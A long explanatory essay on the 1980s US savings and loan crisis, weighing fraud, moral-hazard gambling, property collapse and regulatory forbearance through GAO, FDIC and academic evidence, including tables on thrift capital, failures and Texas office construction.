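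Mankiw's oil argument works better for an office tower in Houston than for Empire's land, whose price came from circular sales. Other evidence partly answers Hall. The GAO (1989) reviewed examination records for 26 failed thrifts, and the Los Angeles Times' *More Than a Whiff of Fraud* reports that the review found conflicts of interest among officers and directors at 20 of them and excessive salaries and benefits at 17. Insiders were therefore probably taking money out of many failed thrifts, but these findings don't show that they had planned the failures or that they took enough to make failure worthwhile.

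Gamblers and looters need different restraints. Higher capital requirements give a gambler more to lose. They also make looting less attractive, but a looter who can inflate the books enough can still recover the larger stake. Stopping looters requires accurate accounts, limits on payments to insiders, and a real risk of prosecution.

### How much of the loss was fraud

The GAO found fraud or insider abuse at all 26 thrifts it examined, which accounted for more than half of the FSLIC's estimated losses on thrifts that failed between January 1985 and September 1987. A week before the GAO previewed its findings for Congress, Bank Board chairman Danny Wall had testified that fraud was apparently involved in only 20 or 25 percent of failures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fraud May Have Big Role in S&L Failures, GAO Says*, regulators had until then treated fraud as a minor issue compared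 with the collapse of oil and property prices in Texas and Oklahoma.

The two claims differ more than the evidence behind them does. The GAO's group included some of the largest failures, so it wasn't typical, and finding abuse at a thrift doesn't show that abuse caused it to fail. William Seidman, who had chaired both the FDIC and the Resolution Trust Corporation, said investigators had found fraud at 60 percent of failed thrifts and that it was the main cause of failure at half of those, which comes to 30 percent of all failures.

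The share of thrift failures that involved fraud can differ from the share of losses that fraud caused, because a crooked thrift can also lose money on honest loans. The National Commission on Financial Institution Reform, Recovery and Enforcement, which reported to the president and Congress in 1993, found "unprecedented fraud and abuse" but did not consider it the only cause of the crisis. The commission is usually cited as estimating that fraud caused 10 to 15 percent of total losses. Since it put the overall cost of the crisis at $150 billion to $175 billion, that would be about $15 billion to $26 billion.

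Akerlof and Romer got a much larger number by adding up the cost of resolving the thrifts where government investigators considered the evidence of fraud strongest. The total was $54 billion, nearly 40 percent of the $140 billion they calculated for the whole cleanup through 1991. It includes every loss at those thrifts, including some that may date from the 1970s, but leaves out several thrifts with no cost estimate and some well-known early prosecutions, such as Empire's. They call the total an order-of-magnitude estimate of what looting might have cost.

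Calavita, Pontell and Tillman argue in *Big Money Crime* (1997) that deliberate insider fraud was central to the crisis. They interviewed 105 officials and used criminal referrals, the reports that examiners and thrifts file when they suspect a crime. They argue that referrals undercount fraud, because more than a third of the people indicted in major Texas thrift cases had never appeared in one. But referrals record only suspicions, and a count of suspects doesn't measure the share of the losses those suspects caused.

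The commission's range seems the better estimate of losses that fraud caused directly, and the $54 billion is closer to the total cost of thrifts where fraud was a serious problem. Neither figure includes undetected looting. If the commission was roughly right, most of the losses had other causes, such as gambling, bad luck and incompetence.

### What depositors and shareholders thought

Gambling by thrifts should have affected market prices. If uninsured depositors demanded higher interest from thrifts that bought certain assets, the depositors must have seen those assets as risky before the losses occurred. And if taking more risk raised the share prices of weak thrifts but not strong ones, shareholders were probably gaining at the insurer's expense.

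Brewer and Mondschean looked for both effects at 75 publicly traded thrift organizations, using quarterly data from 1987 to 1989. They first tested which assets were associated with more volatile share prices, after accounting for each thrift's debt. Only junk bonds, which are high-interest bonds issued by companies with weak credit, and loans for buying land and preparing it for building were associated with higher volatility. Other mortgage assets, non-mortgage loans, and direct investments in real estate were associated with lower volatility.

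They then examined interest rates on large, partly uninsured certificates of deposit. Thrifts with more land loans, more junk bonds or less capital paid higher rates. Thrifts with junk bonds were already paying extra interest before junk-bond prices fell in 1989. This is the article's best evidence that thrifts knew, or could have known, that they were taking risks, rather than buying assets that looked safe and later turned out badly.

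For share prices, they split the sample at tangible capital of 3 percent of assets. As the gambling example predicts, shareholders earned a one-time gain when a thrift below that level bought more junk bonds, even after allowing for movements in the stock and junk-bond markets, but the same purchases had no statistically significant effect at thrifts above it.

Brewer had found a similar pattern in an earlier study of 63 thrifts from 1981 to 1987. He ranked them by how far their share returns would have to fall to wipe out their equity, then compared the riskiest 40 percent with the safest 40 percent. Shareholders in the risky group gained when their thrifts moved from home mortgages into commercial mortgages, land loans, or consumer and business loans. The same moves had no significant effect in the safe group. The thrifts he classed as risky in 1987 already had much less capital in 1984,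 which suggests that at least some of the weakness came before the risk-taking.

Still, the two groups owned surprisingly similar assets. At the end of 1987, commercial property loans made up 13.0 percent of assets in the risky group and 8.9 percent in the safe one, while land loans made up 3.7 and 2.7 percent. Either a few thrifts did most of the gambling, or the risky group chose more dangerous loans within each category, which these totals can't show.

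Another of Brewer and Mondschean's results fits their theory less well. The shares of poorly capitalized thrifts rose with nearly every kind of asset they added, including some that were associated with lower volatility in the first test. If investors were rewarding risk alone, those assets should not have raised share prices. Investors may have been rewarding growth of any kind.

These studies also provide little evidence about the size of the losses. Thrifts held only $14.6 billion of junk bonds at the end of 1988, about 1 percent of the industry's assets, and the top 50 holders had more than 95 percent of the bonds. By 1987 many of the worst property loans in Texas had already gone bad. The samples leave out thrifts without traded shares, including those with a single owner, where Akerlof and Romer think looting was easiest. Brewer and Mondschean conclude that moral hazard, "not simply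 bad luck or delayed closure," led to the crisis. Their evidence supports the claim that weak thrifts had an incentive to gamble and that some did, but it can't show how much they would have lost if regulators had closed insolvent thrifts on time.

Two older studies, which Brewer and Mondschean summarize, deal more directly with the decision to leave thrifts open. James Brickley and Christopher James (1986) used share returns from 1976 to 1983 and found that shares in financially weak thrifts reacted to changes in the solvency rules as if deposit insurance were a valuable asset. So investors seem to have valued a thrift's being allowed to stay open. That makes gambling more plausible, but share prices could have reacted this way even if no thrift had changed its investments.

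James Barth, Philip Bartholomew and Carol Labich (1989) studied the thrifts that regulators resolved in 1988. Resolutions cost more when a thrift had moved further into nontraditional activities and when regulators had tolerated its lack of capital. Barth later judged that delay had added more to the losses than deregulation had. A study of failed thrifts can help explain why some failures cost more than others, but it can't separate gambling from looting. Location may also explain some of the extra cost, since so many of the 1988 failures were in Texas.

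### Who owned the thrift

Between 1983 and 1988, 26.8 percent of thrifts with shareholders failed, against 8.1 percent of mutual thrifts, which had none. These are Benjamin Esty's figures, which Akerlof and Romer quote from a 1992 paper. Both kinds of thrift had the same insurer, regulators and premium, so they should have failed at similar rates if the flat premium alone had caused the failures.

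A mutual thrift had no owner who stood to get rich from a successful gamble, and its managers risked their jobs if the gamble failed. Anthony Saunders and colleagues (1990) reported a similar pattern among banks in the United States, where those controlled by shareholders took more risk than those controlled by managers.

Stock thrifts' growth raised the cost of the cleanup. Their total assets more than quadrupled between 1982 and 1987, while mutual thrifts' assets hardly changed. Akerlof and Romer calculated that if every thrift had lost as much per dollar of 1982 assets as the mutuals did, the cleanup would have cost a little under $60 billion instead of $140 billion, both in 1993 dollars.

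Shareholders' incentives probably do not explain all of the remaining $80 billion. Ambitious mutuals could convert to stock ownership, so some stock thrifts probably had owners and managers who would have pursued growth anyway. Esty's failure rates also do not adjust for location, and stock thrifts may have been more common where property prices fell furthest. Hall considered the gap between stock and mutual failure rates the clearest evidence of looting in the paper, since both kinds of thrift had the same regulators. But he was a little troubled that more than 8 percent of mutuals failed even though their structure ruled out most forms of looting.

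### Distressed banks that did not gamble

More recent evidence from commercial banks points the other way. *How Important Is Moral Hazard For Distressed Banks?* (Ben-David, Palvia and Stulz, 2020) examined quarterly reports from 15,915 banks between 1985 and 1994 and 8,131 between 2005 and 2014. It counted a bank as distressed if the bank was in the bottom tenth on both equity as a share of assets and the Z-score, which compares a bank's equity and profits with how much its profits vary. About 4 percent of the observations in the first period and 3 percent in the second met this definition.

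On average these banks became more cautious. Outside the crisis years, a distressed bank's equity ratio rose by about 0.8 percentage points over the following year. The banks cut dividends, raised new equity, closed branches and shrank their loan books and deposits. Their profits became steadier and their share of bad loans fell. They also lent less to their own executives, whereas we would expect them to lend more if the executives were looting the banks.

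Ben-David and colleagues also looked at banks in the quarters before they failed, because the reckless banks might have failed and dropped out of the data. They found that these banks, too, had been cutting assets, deposits and staff. Their equity ratios fell anyway, because they lost money and most raised no new equity.

This seriously challenges the idea that distress usually leads to gambling, but it is weaker evidence about thrifts. In the earlier period, a bank with equity as high as 6 percent of assets could fall in the bottom tenth, whereas hundreds of thrifts had tangible capital below zero and stayed open for years. Banks also had a different regulator, and the FDIC could take over a failing bank. Ben-David and colleagues add that some banks may have gambled even if the averages don't show it, that banks may have taken risks that don't appear in the reports, and that distressed banks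 might have cut their risk even further without moral hazard.

These results and the evidence from mutual thrifts suggest that most managers in trouble don't gamble, even with insured deposits. The thrift losses could have occurred without most of them gambling, since only a minority of thrifts were losing money even in late 1986.

### Property, taxes and inexperience

Steinreich (2014), in *The Savings and Loan Debacle Twenty-Five Years Later*, wrote that economists still had not settled the causes of the crisis. The main alternative to gambling and looting as an explanation is the regional property collapse. At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts with $14.8 billion in assets were insolvent even under the regulators' lenient accounting rules. Within two years, 225 thrifts with $68.1 billion in assets were insolvent by the same measure, and the FDIC attributes most of the increase to the slump in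 the Southwest.

The property slump cannot explain why so many thrifts were already weak when it began. Measured by tangible capital, 695 thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1984, before oil prices collapsed, and the number was slightly lower two years later. Their owners had reason to gamble before the property market fell. The slump and gambling overlap as explanations for the losses, because bets on property lose money when prices fall, and thrifts' earlier decisions determined which of them had the most to lose.

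Thrifts may also have helped cause the collapse. Akerlof and Romer compare office construction in Houston, where energy companies occupied 45 percent of office space, with that in Dallas and Fort Worth, the center of activity for Texas thrifts, where energy companies occupied 10.5 percent.

| Year | Dallas/Fort Worth: new offices (million sq. ft.) | Vacant | Houston: new offices (million sq. ft.) | Vacant |
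|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 14.8 | 11% | 22.5 | 8% |
| 1983 | 14.9 | 20% | 29.2 | 20% |
| 1984 | 10.8 | 19% | 10.9 | 24% |
| 1985 (estimated) | 20.0 | 23% | 3.5 | 24% |
| 1986 | 14.1 | 32% | 4.3 | 32% |
| 1987 | 7.3 | 32% | 0.6 | 29% |

In 1983, a fifth of the offices were empty in both Houston and Dallas-Fort Worth. Houston's builders cut back sharply the next year, but building in Dallas-Fort Worth peaked in 1985. This was partly because Dallas-Fort Worth had a more diversified economy, so developers there had better reason to expect new tenants. Akerlof and Romer think reckless thrift lending explains much of the rest of the difference. In their model, some developers study the local economy, while others assume that a high land price means strong demand. If nine-tenths of developers follow the price, money from looters raises it ten times as much as it would if everyone were well informed.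 Hall thought this assumed "incredible naivete" on the part of honest developers. The FDIC agrees with the more modest claim that thrift lending added to the overbuilding, and that claim doesn't depend on the model.

Tax law also helped to push property prices up and then down. The 1981 tax act gave individuals strong incentives to invest in real estate, which contributed to overbuilding. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 withdrew many of these benefits, so buildings that investors had bought partly for their tax losses became less attractive to own. The 1986 change probably increased thrifts' losses, but none of the studies above isolates its effect on thrifts, and oil prices halved the same year. Because the change applied nationwide to both mutual and stock thrifts, it can explain why some failed and others didn't only if those that failed had more money in the affected property.

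Inexperience is harder to rule out. Regulators issued nearly 500 new thrift charters between 1980 and 1986, more than 200 of them in 1984 and 1985. The newcomers included dentists who had never run a financial institution and property developers with serious conflicts of interest. They could have made terrible loans without meaning to gamble or steal, and uninsured depositors would have demanded higher interest for incompetence just as for deliberate risk.

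The share-price tests count against incompetence as the full explanation. Bad lending should lower any thrift's share price, so it can't easily explain why riskier assets raised the share prices of weak thrifts and had no effect on those of strong ones. But the tests exclude thrifts whose shares didn't trade, so they provide little evidence about a dentist who owned one outright. Deposit insurance, unlike inexperience, does explain why anyone would lend to such an owner.

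## How insolvent thrifts were kept open

An insolvent thrift can gamble only while its regulator leaves it open. During the 1980s the Bank Board left hundreds open after they had lost their capital, a policy known as forbearance. It rarely had to exempt them explicitly from its capital rules, because between 1980 and 1982 it lowered the amount of capital a thrift had to hold and widened what counted as capital.

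### Lowering the requirement

Until 1980 a thrift needed capital of 5 percent of its insured deposits. The Bank Board cut this to 4 percent in November 1980 and to 3 percent in January 1982. For the invented thrift with $95 million of deposits, the minimum fell from $4.75 million to $2.85 million. With capital of $5 million, it could now lose $2.15 million before falling below the minimum, up from $250,000. The change gave it a little over a year at the rate it was losing money when deposits cost 11 percent.

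Two older rules lowered the real requirement further. A thrift could measure its deposits as a five-year average, and a new thrift had twenty years to reach the full percentage. If a thrift had $100 million of deposits for four years and then tripled them, its five-year average would be $140 million. It would need $4.2 million of capital, or 1.4 percent of its $300 million of deposits. The FDIC notes that a new thrift could start with $2 million of capital and hold $1.3 billion in assets by the end of its first year.

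Congress allowed this. The 1980 law replaced the fixed 5 percent with a range of 3 to 6 percent. The 1982 law dropped the range and required only "adequate reserves in a form satisfactory" to the FSLIC.

### Counting losses and promises as capital

From September 1981, a thrift that sold an old mortgage at a loss because interest rates had risen could spread the loss over ten years. If it sold a $100,000 loan for $80,000, standard accounting rules would have required it to record the $20,000 loss immediately. The Bank Board's rules let it record $2,000 a year and list the unrecorded part of the loss as an asset. A year after the sale, that asset was still $18,000.

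That same month the FSLIC began to buy certificates from troubled thrifts, more often with its own promissory notes than with cash. The Garn–St Germain Act added a second kind, net worth certificates, for thrifts with capital below 3 percent. The thrift gave the FSLIC a certificate, received a note and counted the certificate as capital. The GAO's *Thrift Industry* (1987) reports that, according to the Bank Board, a main purpose of all these devices was to raise thrifts' capital to the required minimum so that the FSLIC would not have to take them over. In late 1982 the Bank Board also let thrifts count any rise in the appraised value of their own offices as capital.

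### Supervisory goodwill

In the most important change, the Bank Board let healthy thrifts that took over insolvent ones count the resulting goodwill, called "supervisory goodwill," toward their capital. Goodwill is the accounting entry for what a buyer pays for a company beyond the market value of its assets minus its debts. It usually represents something like loyal customers, but in these mergers it mostly represented the amount by which the insolvent thrift's debts exceeded the market value of its assets.

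The FDIC explains goodwill accounting with the loan from its interest-rate illustration. A buyer pays nothing for a thrift that has one $100,000 mortgage at 8 percent and owes a depositor $100,000. Because market rates have risen, the buyer records the mortgage at $80,000, but it takes on the full $100,000 debt to the depositor. It records the $20,000 difference as goodwill.

The borrower will still repay $100,000 on a loan that the buyer has recorded at $80,000. The buyer adds the $20,000 difference, called the discount, to income over the life of the loan, usually about ten years. The buyer must also write off the goodwill as an expense. Until July 1982 the Bank Board required this within ten years too, so the two entries canceled out at $2,000 a year each. The Bank Board then adopted the 40-year limit used in standard accounting.

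| | Each year, years 1–10 | Each year, years 11–40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount added to income | +$2,000 | 0 | +$20,000 |
| Goodwill written off | −$500 | −$500 | −$20,000 |
| Paper profit or loss | +$1,500 | −$500 | 0 |

The merger earns nothing over 40 years, but it adds $1,500 a year to reported profit for the first ten. The income from the discount is real, because the borrower repays the whole loan. The matching loss already exists on the day of the merger, but little of it appears in the accounts until much later.

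On the same terms, a buyer of the hypothetical thrift would record $11 million of goodwill and a $16 million discount on the mortgages. These entries would raise the buyer's reported profit by about $1.3 million a year for ten years, hiding most of the thrift's $1.85 million annual loss.

Being allowed to count goodwill as capital gave healthy thrifts a reason to take over insolvent ones without asking the FSLIC to cover the whole shortfall, and the Bank Board encouraged these takeovers. Goodwill in the industry grew from $7.9 billion in June 1982 to $22 billion at the end of 1983, when it made up 67 percent of regulatory capital. Timothy Ryan, who later ran the agency that replaced the Bank Board as thrift supervisor, told Congress that thrifts could "literally 'manufacture' earnings and capital" by buying other thrifts. When Congress stopped letting thrifts count this goodwill in 1989,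 some of the buyers sued.

### What the books showed

The GAO broke down the capital of the 222 thrifts that were insolvent under standard accounting at the end of 1982. All figures are percentages of assets, and the GAO's components do not add up exactly to its totals.

| | End of 1982 | End of 1983 | End of 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangible capital | −7.48 | −8.85 | −4.30 |
| Goodwill | 4.11 | 6.31 | 4.57 |
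| Capital under standard accounting | −3.37 | −2.54 | 0.27 |
| Deferred losses | 3.86 | 3.41 | 2.94 |
| Certificates | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Appraised gains on offices | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Regulatory capital | 1.18 | 1.82 | 3.88 |

During 1983 these thrifts' tangible capital fell while their regulatory capital rose. By the end of 1985 the group's capital was above the 3 percent minimum on the Bank Board's measure, but its tangible capital was negative by more than 4 percent of assets. Goodwill and deferred losses accounted for nearly all of the difference. The certificates, probably the best known of the devices, contributed very little.

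The choice of measure also decided how many insolvent thrifts there appeared to be. At the end of 1984 the three counts were:

| Measure | Insolvent thrifts | Their assets ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Tangible capital | 695 | 360.2 |
| Standard accounting | 434 | 101.6 |
| Regulatory accounts | 71 | 14.8 |

The number of thrifts that were insolvent by tangible net worth rose from 415 at the end of 1982 to 705 at the end of 1985, when they held $358 billion in assets.

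Supervisors had to work from the regulatory accounts because enforcement depended on the capital rule, which the Bank Board had written in terms of its own accounting. A thrift that reported 3 percent had met its requirement, even if its assets would have sold for far less than its deposits. The FDIC describes the Bank Board as trapped by its own policies, since it could not act until a thrift was insolvent under the most lenient of the three measures. In *Net Worth Certificate Assistance Programs* (1984), the GAO urged both the Bank Board and the FDIC to warn readers when their published figures departed from standard accounting.

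Insolvent thrifts also needed cash to meet withdrawals, which paper capital could not provide. The regional Federal Home Loan Banks lent it to them, and where a thrift had too little collateral, the FSLIC could guarantee the loan. By September 1986, these loans funded 11.3 percent of the assets of thrifts that were insolvent in both 1982 and 1986, compared with 8.0 percent for the whole industry.

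In 1985 the Bank Board began replacing the managers of some failed thrifts while leaving the thrifts open, and most of these thrifts kept losing money. In February 1987 it announced that it was unlikely to enforce the 3 percent capital minimum against well-run thrifts in depressed regions if they had at least 0.5 percent. This was more candid than inflating the capital figures, but it also kept thrifts with too little capital in business.

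### Why officials waited

The FSLIC could not afford to close the insolvent thrifts. The 1993 national commission estimated that closing the thrifts without tangible capital in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the FSLIC had $6.3 billion. About $0.6 billion of that was premiums that thrifts had prepaid and still listed as assets, so spending it would have reduced the thrifts' capital.

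Regulators closed and merged fewer thrifts as the number of insolvent ones grew. By the GAO's count, they resolved 213 failed thrifts in 1982, 70 in 1983 and 39 in 1984, while the number insolvent under standard accounting rose from 222 to 434. By April 1987 the FSLIC had less than $1 billion in cash and short-term securities to protect about $900 billion of deposits. Wolf (1989), in *Failed Financial Institutions*, told a House committee on the GAO's behalf that by 1987 the Bank Board had little alternative to forbearance. Garcia argued similarly in *The FSLIC Is "Broke" in More Ways Than One* that the empty fund had forced regulators into second-best measures that often did not work.

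Nobody refilled the FSLIC's empty insurance fund. A cabinet council under Treasury Secretary Donald Regan set the Reagan administration's policy on thrifts, and the FDIC says the council adamantly opposed spending government cash on them. The Treasury and the White House budget office urged the Bank Board to use FSLIC notes and other forms of forbearance, which did not immediately add to the federal deficit. The administration also worried that closing many thrifts at once would alarm the public.

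Healthy thrifts also had reason to resist recapitalizing the FSLIC, because they might have to provide the money. Garcia called it punitive for Congress and the administration to make them pay for the cleanup. Her objection is understandable, since they had not caused the losses. But if neither taxpayers nor thrifts would pay, the FSLIC could only wait.

Many officials also believed that the insolvencies existed only on paper and would disappear when interest rates fell. Some thought a thrift should stay open as long as it had cash. Roger Mehle, a former assistant Treasury secretary, testified to that effect when a failed thrift sued the Bank Board. He had earlier pointed out that borrowers paid thrifts in cash, while thrifts mostly credited interest to savers' accounts. He said he wished that "my income was in cash and my expenses in the form of bookkeeping entries." His argument holds only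 while savers leave the interest in their accounts, which they did because the government had insured it.

### Kane's account of the officials

*Capital Forbearance and Thrifts* (DeGennaro and Thomson, 1992) summarizes Edward Kane's 1989 argument that officials' own interests helped to explain the delay in closing insolvent thrifts. Taxpayers rely on regulators to keep the system sound and losses low, much as shareholders rely on managers. But regulators also have to satisfy politicians and the industry, and consider their own careers. Delay can therefore suit them even when it raises the expected cost to taxpayers.

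The thrift from the gambling example, which owes 100 and holds 95, shows why an official might delay closing an insolvent thrift. If the official closes it today, the insurer records a loss of 5 this year. If the official waits and the owners place their bet, the insurer's expected loss rises to 24, but it records no loss this year. There is a one-in-five chance that the bet wins and the official looks patient and wise. Otherwise, the insurer records a loss of 30 later, quite possibly after the official has left.

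Kane and Yu (1994), in *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Tab for the FSLIC*, add that the lenient rules helped the FSLIC avoid recording the industry's losses in its accounts, which protected the reputations and careers of its top officials. They also cite Kane's view (1987, 1989) that letting thrifts continue their risky bets rewarded a few lucky owners and managers and raised the total bill for taxpayers. By then the FSLIC was in much the same position as its insolvent thrifts, because once losses exceeded its reserves, any further losses would fall on somebody else.

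Kane's theory explains the accounting changes better than a shortage of money does. An insurer that was only short of money could have published the true figure and asked Congress for the difference. It is harder to show that officials were protecting their careers, because the Treasury was pressing them to do the same thing. DeGennaro and Thomson accept much of Kane's account, but they say regulators could not have closed large numbers of thrifts without new money, even if it had been in their interest.

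### The case for waiting

Forbearance was a defensible choice in 1982. Thrifts were in trouble because interest rates had risen, and they most needed rates to fall. A regulator who closed them would have had to sell sound mortgages when their prices were near their lowest. The GAO judged the decision "not unreasonable" and pointed out that Congress had also chosen forbearance. Rates did fall, and by August 1982 three-month Treasury bills yielded less than 10 percent.

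The bet was still somewhat lopsided because, as DeGennaro and Thomson point out, homeowners can repay early. If market rates rise from 8 to 10 percent, an 8 percent mortgage of $100,000 loses up to $20,000 of its value. If rates fall to 6 percent, the mortgage should be worth far more than $100,000, but the borrower can refinance and repay only the $100,000. A fall in rates could restore the value an old mortgage had lost but could not produce much of a gain to cover losses elsewhere.

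By the mid-1980s, the original case for waiting to close insolvent thrifts had largely disappeared. Troubled thrifts now suffered mainly from bad assets, which in the FSLIC's experience were at least as likely to get worse as to get better.

The GAO traced what had happened to two groups of weak thrifts by September 1986, after nearly four years of mostly favorable conditions.

| Position in September 1986 | Insolvent at end of 1982 | Barely solvent at end of 1982 |
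|---|---|---|
| Closed, merged or reorganized | 77 (35%) | 170 (19%) |
| Insolvent | 80 (36%) | 186 (20%) |
| Capital of 0 to 3 percent | 35 (16%) | 280 (31%) |
| Capital above 3 percent | 30 (14%) | 280 (31%) |
| Total | 222 | 916 |

The GAO called the results mixed. It considered 25 of the 222 insolvent thrifts fully recovered, meaning they were profitable and had capital above 3 percent of assets. That count may be generous, because it relies on standard accounting, which includes goodwill. Another 17 now had capital below minus 10 percent. The barely solvent thrifts did much better, and closing all of them in 1982 would have been wasteful.

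### Whether waiting paid

Forbearance can save many thrifts and still lose money overall if the others lose enough. Brumbaugh and Carron argued in 1987 that forbearance had turned the first crisis into a near-disaster, but they were writing before the largest failures. Determining whether forbearance lost money required comparing the cost of closing a group of weak thrifts early with what the same group cost later.

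DeGennaro and Thomson made that comparison for the 996 thrifts, almost a quarter of the industry, that failed the capital standard at the end of 1979. That number seems hard to reconcile with the GAO's recollection that the Bank Board had acted quickly in the 1970s against thrifts below the minimum. DeGennaro and Thomson dropped the thrifts that closed or merged in 1980 and followed the remaining 952 until July 1992.

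They estimated what each thrift's assets and debts were worth at market interest rates in December 1979. Closing the insolvent thrifts in 1980 would have cost about $8.4 billion, or up to $14.7 billion under less favorable assumptions. By 1992 regulators had closed 361 of the 952 directly, at an estimated cost of $49.7 billion. Discounted to June 1980 at the interest rate on Treasury debt, that is $20.3 billion, more than double the $8.4 billion estimate for closing the insolvent thrifts in 1980.

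The estimate of the later cost is probably too low. It leaves out 103 thrifts that merged into thrifts outside the sample and later failed with them, as well as any that were still open in 1992 but likely to fail. It also counts only direct costs, which excludes the damage insolvent thrifts did to competitors by overpaying for deposits.

The estimated cost of closing the thrifts early may also be too low. DeGennaro and Thomson allowed only 0.5 percent of assets for legal and administrative expenses. Kane and Yu cite Christopher James's study of bank failures, which put these expenses at 10 percent, and Thomson's reply that they were at most 3.5 percent. The 952 thrifts had about $140 billion in assets, so at 3.5 percent closing them early would have cost around $12.5 billion, still well below $20.3 billion. At 10 percent it would have cost nearly $22 billion, and the direct saving would disappear.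 Thomson's figure seems more plausible because he based it on the FDIC's total spending on these expenses.

The study starts in 1979, and interest rates kept rising until 1981, so even a thrift that took no new risks would have become more deeply insolvent. Some of the extra cost therefore came from rising rates, not from what thrifts did while they stayed open. The study also measures the results of waiting from a date before rates had peaked, and officials who decided to wait in 1982 faced better odds.

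Benston and Carhill (1992), in *FSLIC forbearance and the thrift debacle*, reached the opposite conclusion. According to Kane and Yu, they used thrifts' financial reports from 1985 to 1989 and found that forbearance had been profitable for taxpayers. Their main argument was that many troubled thrifts had chosen not to take excessive risks. That fits later evidence that most distressed banks became more cautious, and it is a fair answer to the assumption that every insolvent thrift gambled.

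Kane and Yu used the same reports to estimate the market value of every thrift's assets and debts. The number of thrifts insolvent at market value fell from 1,073 at the end of 1985 to 676 at the end of 1989, but their combined shortfall grew from $31.8 billion to $43.1 billion. Between 1986 and 1989, about as many thrifts regained solvency (747) as became insolvent (685).

Much of the disagreement is about who gained from the recoveries. When an insolvent thrift stays open, the insurer in effect supplies the capital that the owners have lost. A private investor would demand shares in return, but the FSLIC generally did not, so it bore the losses of thrifts that got worse while the owners kept the gains of those that recovered. In 1987, the best year, the owners of recovering thrifts gained $8.3 billion of positive capital. Kane and Yu therefore charge 20 percent a year on the FSLIC's hidden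 stake, the return an investor might have demanded for so much risk, and conclude on that basis that forbearance was costly.

The 20 percent figure is a judgment, and the result is less one-sided without it. Kane and Yu found that between 1985 and 1988, waiting one more year would have produced a gross gain about as often as a loss. But the policy as a whole seems unlikely to have paid for itself, because the shortfall at the thrifts still open was larger at the end of the period than at the start, and regulators had meanwhile spent tens of billions of dollars closing others.

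### The savings banks

Mutual savings banks held the same kind of long-term mortgages as thrifts, and the same rise in interest rates ruined many of them. The FDIC, which insured them, also practiced forbearance, but its certificate program gave more help to fewer institutions than the FSLIC's did. According to the GAO, by June 1984 the FDIC had provided $486 million to 26 savings banks, an average of almost $19 million, while the FSLIC had provided $113 million to 74 thrifts, an average of about $1.5 million. Most of the institutions in both programs were still losing money then.

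The 1993 national commission thought the FDIC's version had worked better, partly because the FDIC relied less on accounting devices and limited the savings banks' growth. Such limits let a savings bank wait for interest rates to fall while preventing it from collecting new deposits to fund risky investments. Between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, thrifts' assets grew more than twice as fast as those of savings banks.

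The comparison suggests that forbearance did the most harm when insolvent institutions were also free to expand. It does not isolate the effect of the growth limits, because the FDIC also had stronger supervision and still had money to close the savings banks that did not recover.

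## How weak supervision let risky growth through

In the early 1980s, a thrift with hardly any capital could multiply in size within a year, and the federal examiner who inspected it could do little more than write a report.

### Examiners who could not give orders

Examiners worked for the Bank Board in Washington, but the power to act on their findings belonged to supervisory agents at the twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks. According to the FDIC, an agent saw an examiner's report only after several layers of review, sometimes months after the date it described. The president of each regional bank was the chief supervisor for the region and in effect answered to nobody. Thrifts owned the regional banks, and so indirectly employed the agents who were supposed to restrain them.

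Examiners suspected the agents, who earned far more, of being friends of the industry, and the agents thought of examiners as "low paid, heavy drinking specialists in trivial details."

*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) traces this arrangement to lobbying by the U.S. League of Savings Institutions, the thrifts' trade association. Its leaders believed that many institutions had failed needlessly in the Great Depression because examiners had too much freedom to judge what assets were worth. Thrift examiners therefore checked whether a thrift had followed specific rules, not whether its loans were sound. Until 1987 they had no authority to classify loans by likelihood of repayment or to make a thrift promptly set aside money for losses. A League lobbyist later admitted that "we probably gave the business too much protection against unwarranted supervisory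 action."

Weak supervision did little harm while thrifts made only home loans. Borrowers rarely defaulted, and when they did, the house was usually worth more than the debt. Judging a loan on a half-built office park takes more skill, and the Bank Board had trouble hiring people who could do it. In 1984 its examiners earned $24,775 on average, compared with $30,764 at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, $32,505 at the FDIC and $37,900 at the Federal Reserve. Thrifts paid even more and regularly hired away experienced examiners, which left few people to train the new ones.

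The White House budget office limited the Bank Board's pay and staff numbers, and the Reagan administration pressed all the banking agencies to cut examiners. Spending less on examiners saved taxpayers nothing, because the industry paid for its own examination.

The Bank Board had much the same enforcement powers as the bank agencies but used them far less. Through 1984 it generally had only five enforcement lawyers, or about one for every 600 thrifts. With so few lawyers, it could not sustain long contests, so it accepted weaker terms and pursued only its strongest cases. It usually avoided accusing thrifts of unsafe practices because it had few precedents to rely on, and so it never built them up.

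### New money, new loans and new owners

The 1980 law raised insurance coverage from $40,000 to $100,000 per account and began to phase out the ceilings on deposit interest. A thrift could now attract as much money as it wanted by paying a little more than its rivals. Brokers made this easier by collecting money from clients such as pension funds and credit unions and placing it wherever rates were highest. To keep $10 million fully insured, a broker had to divide it among 250 accounts at different institutions under the old limit, but only 100 under the new one.

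The thrifts that grew fastest relied most on large deposits and short-term borrowing against securities. In June 1984, thrifts growing by less than 15 percent a year got more than 80 percent of their funds from ordinary retail deposits. For thrifts growing by more than 50 percent a year, the share was 59 percent, and most of the rest came from those two sources.

The 1980 law also gave federal thrifts more authority to make acquisition, development and construction loans, which pay for land and for building on it. The 1982 law removed the limit on loan size relative to property value, so federal thrifts could lend a developer 100 percent of a project's appraised value. Until 1980 the Bank Board had set minimum capital by type of asset, at 3 percent for single-family mortgages, 7 percent for commercial property loans and 8 percent for land and construction loans. That rule partly served the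 purpose of a risk-based premium by requiring more capital for riskier assets, and it ended in the same year Congress began to widen thrifts' powers.

Congress had a respectable reason for granting these powers. A construction loan comes due in two or three years, so rising interest rates would hurt a thrift much less than they had with thirty-year mortgages. Reformers had recommended broader powers since the early 1970s, but they had also recommended stronger supervision and changes to deposit insurance, which Congress left out. The FDIC's *The Banking Crises of the 1980s and Early 1990s* (1998) likewise criticizes Congress for generally doing nothing to restrict the added risk that deregulation allowed.

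In April 1982 the Bank Board, acting on its own, also dropped its limits on who could own a federal thrift. A thrift with shareholders had needed at least 400, three-quarters of them local, and no one could own more than 10 percent. Now a single person could own a thrift and could pay for it with land instead of cash. Under the capital rules described earlier, each dollar the owner put in could support $650 of assets by the end of the first year. The Bank Board had also stopped asking whether a community needed another thrift, and it approved any application with competent managers and a sound business plan.

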